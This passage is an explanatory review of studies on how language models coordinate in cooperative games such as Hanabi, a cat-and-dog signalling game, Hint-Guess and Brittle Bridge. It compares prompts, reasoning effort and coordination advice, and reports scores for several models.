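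It is harder to say why Sherlock helped. It adds deductions, strategy advice and a reasoning procedure all at once, so its advantage over Watson is not the value of the deductions alone. A smaller experiment gives some idea of their separate effects. Grok-3 Mini played one five-player shuffle ten times with each of several prompts, including one from SPIN-Bench, an earlier benchmark that also lists what each card could be:

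| Prompt | Average score |
|---|---|
| Watson | 12.2 |
| SPIN-Bench | 14.5 |
| SPIN-Bench without the computed deductions | 15.4 |
| Sherlock | 16.1 |

The average score rose slightly when the deductions were removed. Grok-3 Mini apparently made little use of the lists until the Sherlock prompt included an instruction to calculate with them. The samples are small, however. Without one game that ended with 3 points, the Watson average would have been 13.2.

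Published scores can differ by much more than this. SPIN-Bench reported 6 points for DeepSeek-R1 in two-player games, while Ramesh and colleagues measured 14.2 with the sparser Watson prompt. Prompt wording is unlikely to be the main reason for the gap, since Grok-3 Mini scored higher with the SPIN-Bench prompt than with Watson. SPIN-Bench did not report how many games it ran, so its figure may come from very few.

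Training does not remove the effect of help in the prompt either. Ramesh and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-4B, a small model, on moves that a language model had rated. Its average score rose from 4.8 to 12.3 under Sherlock and from 1.7 to 8.3 under Mycroft, so the same trained model still scored four points higher with the help included under Sherlock.

### One stronger teammate

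Ramesh and colleagues tested cross-play by putting one Grok-3 Mini into teams of o4-mini under Mycroft. Teams of only o4-mini averaged 11.3 points, and teams of only Grok-3 Mini averaged 14.9. They report that the single stronger player raised the average by about 1.7 points. If each seat contributed equally to the score, one Grok-3 Mini would have added an average of about 1.2 points across the four team sizes, so the mixed teams did at least as well as expected from the two models' separate results. By contrast, many agents trained in self-play score close to zero with unfamiliar partners.

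This does not show that the two models understood each other's implied meanings. Players who rely only on the literal content of hints have few conventions that could clash. Fukushima and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 played almost only cards that were certain to be playable. Two such players would work together smoothly without inferring much. The test also covered only one pair of models and included no people.

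Hayler and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion with a smaller version of Hanabi, which has three colours, three ranks, a maximum score of 9 points and only one life for the team. The models they tested scored well below the 7.7 points that a reinforcement learning agent achieves. Most failures came from mismatched assumptions about conventions. Often the receiver assumed the good-touch principle, under which every hinted card should eventually be useful, but the hint giver did not.

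The difference in rules may explain part of the disagreement. The small game ends at the first wrong play, while a team in the full game can survive two and, under partial scoring, keeps its points even after a third.

### Cat and dog with an unknown code

The cat-and-dog game separates the problem of conventions from memory and card counting. Alice can use the free lamp, pay to remove the barrier or quit, and Bob may read the lamp by the opposite code. The table gives the pair's average points:

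| Alice's choice | Bob uses her code | Bob uses the opposite code | Either code equally likely | Bob always quits when he sees only the lamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use the lamp | 10 | −10 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Remove the barrier | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Quit | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With a stranger, using the lamp is therefore worse than either removing the barrier or quitting. If Bob sees only the lamp, he can guess the code or quit for half a point. Guessing is better when he is more than 52.5% sure of the code, because at 52.5% the expected score from guessing is 20 × 0.525 − 10 = 0.5, the same as for quitting. If he has no reason to prefer one code, he should quit.

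Hayler and colleagues asked each model for its move 100 times in the same situation. Grok 4.1 Fast and Qwen3-Max-Thinking, playing Alice, turned on the lamp no matter which animal they saw. A lamp that is always on carries no information, so Bob can only guess, and guessing averages zero points. Grok paired with a copy of itself averaged −0.75 points over 100 games and finished with zero or less in 53% of them. Two much smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, removed the barrier when playing Alice and quit when playing Bob if they saw only the lamp.

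The models recognized that the barrier was an option, but they tended to pick a code instead to avoid losing 5 points, and then described that code as the natural one. Gemini 3 Pro at least chose the same code every time, "on means cat", which worked with a copy of itself but failed with others.

### Telling a model that its partner is a copy

Using the lamp with a copy of itself makes sense for a model only if the copies share a code. To find out whether they do, Hayler and colleagues ran the variant in which the prompt describes the other player as an identical instance of the model.

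The true information made play worse. GPT-5.2 removed the barrier about 75% of the time without the information, but only about 5% of the time with it. In the remaining cases it turned the lamp on for both animals. If Bob guesses whenever he sees only the lamp, these rates imply an average of about 3.8 points without the information and 0.3 with it. Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think had removed the barrier more than 95% of the time, but once they had the information, they did so only around 50% of the time when the animal was a dog. When playing as Bob, the models also guessed more often instead of quitting.

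The models acted as though they shared a code with their copies, but they had none. GPT-5.2 would seem fairly cautious with partners to a researcher who ran only the standard version, but reckless to one who ran only the version with the added sentence.

Information about the partner mattered much less in a different kind of game. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked pairs to name the same thing, such as a city or a letter of the alphabet, without communicating. Copies of one model matched 72% of the time on average, compared with 31% for people. Telling the models that they faced an identical copy or "another person" changed what they wrote about the other player but had little effect on the results. One likely reason is that the most prominent city is a good answer with either partner, whereas in the cat-and-dog game, whether a gamble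 makes sense can depend on who the partner is.

Models also respond very differently to such information. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) gave nine models a score from 0% to 100% for how similar their opponent was to them, then had them play the prisoner's dilemma. Models from DeepSeek, Kimi and Gemma switched abruptly to full cooperation at a certain level of similarity, while Gemini and Grok changed over several levels. These results show that models use information about similarity, but not that it would help them coordinate in Hanabi, because players in the prisoner's dilemma do not share a score.

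### New names for the same signals

In another variation, Hayler and colleagues replaced "light on" and "light off" with "red light" and "blue light". The payoffs stayed the same and a stranger's code was still unknown, but the GPT models removed the barrier more often, perhaps because red and blue have no obvious match with cat and dog. Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think removed it less often. When the researchers translated the game into German, Qwen3-14B quit more often as Alice.

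Some models based their codes on alphabetical order. "Cat" comes before "dog" and "off" before "on", so this rule would pair "off" with the cat. Treating off and on as 0 and 1 gives the same pairing. Other models put "on" first and paired it with the cat. In German, *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat), so two agents using the same rule in different languages could end up with opposite codes.

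A label can also lead a model to pass up the option worth the most points. In a game with several levers, agents could match on the one worth 1.01 points or on one marked with a big red arrow. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the lever with the arrow in all six runs, while Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the one worth most. Either choice could be sensible, depending on the partner, and a person might well notice the arrow first.

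### Playing turn by turn or writing a program

Hayler and colleagues used the models as text agents, which are given the current situation and answer with a move, and as code agents, which write a program for both roles before the game begins. The code agents' prompt includes a warning that incompatible conventions often cause failure.

In the cat-and-dog game, the programs had these average scores:

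| Model that wrote the program | With its own partner program | With another program by the same model | With programs by other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10.0 | 10.0 | −1.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.6 | 9.5 | −3.0 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 10.0 | 3.3 | 0.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.0 | −3.3 | 0.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9.2 | −7.5 | 1.2 |

The middle column comes from only three pairings per model, so the order of the lower rows means little. But GPT-5.2's programs agreed with one another almost perfectly, even though the same model had no reliable code when it played turn by turn. A model's compatibility with its copies can therefore depend on how the experimenter asks it to play.

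Names and features helped text agents much more in Hint-Guess. Each player has a hand of cards, and each card has two features, such as a letter and a number. Only the hinter knows which of the guesser's cards is the target. The hinter shows a card from their own hand, and the team scores a point if the guesser picks the target.

The obvious hint is a card identical to the target, and the next best is a card that shares one feature with it. But sometimes the best hint is a card that matches none of the guesser's cards. For example, the guesser might hold A1 and B2, with B2 as the target, while the hinter holds A1 and C3. Showing A1 would point to the wrong card, so the hinter shows C3. The guesser can reason that a hinter who meant A1 would have shown A1, and picks B2. The players don't have to agree on this in advance, just as they don't have to agree that "blue" probably means the blue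 square.

Hayler and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.1 Fast on four kinds of hands:

| What the hint requires | Human-like hints | Games won |
|---|---|---|
| An identical card | 100% | 100% |
| One matching feature | 100% | 100% |
| A card that matches nothing, to rule out the alternative | 100% | 100% |
| A partial match and ruling out the alternative | 94% | 92% |

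All the hints that were not human-like came from Grok. In a broader test, pairs of text agents matched the human average of 0.75 points per game, which Hayler and colleagues cite from earlier research. The models played only with other models, so the result shows that their hints resemble people's but not whether people would understand them as well.

Code agents did poorly at the same game. Their programs sorted the cards or matched them by position, and none used the reasoning in the third row. A text agent only has to work out what makes sense for the cards it sees, while a code agent has to write rules that cover every possible hand. Hayler and colleagues caution that the two set-ups are not directly comparable, but a benchmark that used only programs would have missed an ability that the models clearly have.

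### More reasoning and newer models

Allowing a model to reason for longer did not always make it more careful. GPT-5 mini's average in the cat-and-dog game fell from 3.2 points with low reasoning effort to 0.9 with high effort, because it more often convinced itself that a shared code existed. Three newer and larger models went the other way, though by very different amounts. The table shows how often they removed the barrier as Alice:

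| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 6% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 13% | 74% |
| Grok 4.5 | 26% | 46% | 49% |

Newer models were not consistently better either. GPT-5.6 Sol removed the barrier far less often than the older GPT-5.2. But in a later test, Gemini 3.1 Pro earned exactly 5 points in every game it played as Alice, which suggests that it always removed the barrier, whereas Gemini 3 Pro had relied on its own code.

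### Shared principles and too much caution

Developers who cannot agree on a code for every game might still agree on general advice. Hayler and colleagues call such advice a coordination-friendly definition. Their handwritten version tells an agent to avoid any move that relies on an arbitrary convention. The agent should check whether a different code would work equally well or whether two similar players could swap roles, and look for another move if either is true.

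With this advice in their prompts, Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.2 earned exactly 5 points in the cat-and-dog game in all 16 combinations of Alice and Bob. Without it, the combinations averaged 3.3. Examples of good play from three other games raised the average only to 4.3, and some pairs still lost points. Each combination played just five games, but the advice removed every failure. It also raised code agents' average score with programs written by other models from −0.5 to 4.5.

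The same advice can make agents too cautious when a game lasts longer. In a ten-round version, removing the barrier every time earns 50 points. A pair that risks using a signal in the first round learns from the result what the signal meant, and can then earn 10 points in each of the other nine. Even if the first guess is no better than chance, the pair averages 90 points.

In Brittle Bridge, two players have to cross a bridge that collapses, with a 1,000-point penalty, if both stay on it too long. One has to go first, but the advice discourages choosing that player arbitrarily. Pairs of Grok 4.1 Fast players sometimes waited for each other indefinitely.

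| Grok 4.1 Fast with a copy | Average score without advice | Average score with advice | Failures without advice | Failures with advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten rounds of signalling | 95.8 | 50.0 | 4% | 0% |
| Brittle Bridge | −149.7 | −15.9 | 14% | 30% |

In both games, the failure rate and the average score moved in ways that support opposite conclusions about the advice. In the signalling game, Hayler and colleagues count a result of 49.5 or less as a failure, so agents that always take the safe 50 points never fail, although they earn barely half of what they did before. On the bridge, the advice doubled the failure rate but greatly improved the average, because it replaced rare, heavy losses with deadlocks that lost few points. Hayler and colleagues report that the advice reduced failures in six of nine games for Grok and five of nine for GPT-5.2, but those counts include the signalling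 game, where both models lost many points.

A program also searched for better advice by rewriting it and testing the results. The best version is a single sentence that favours moves that make sense under several interpretations a partner might have. It helped Grok more than the handwritten advice did and brought modest gains for pairs of different models. Neither piece of advice improved scores in the small Hanabi game.

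Hayler and colleagues prefer too much caution to relying on codes that may not match, and point out that Off-Belief Learning would have the same weakness in repeated games. The handwritten advice should also suit a human partner in a single game with a stranger, because anyone can name an animal they can see. Over ten rounds, a person might expect to settle on a code after the first one or two, but an agent following the advice would keep giving up 5 points each time to avoid using it.
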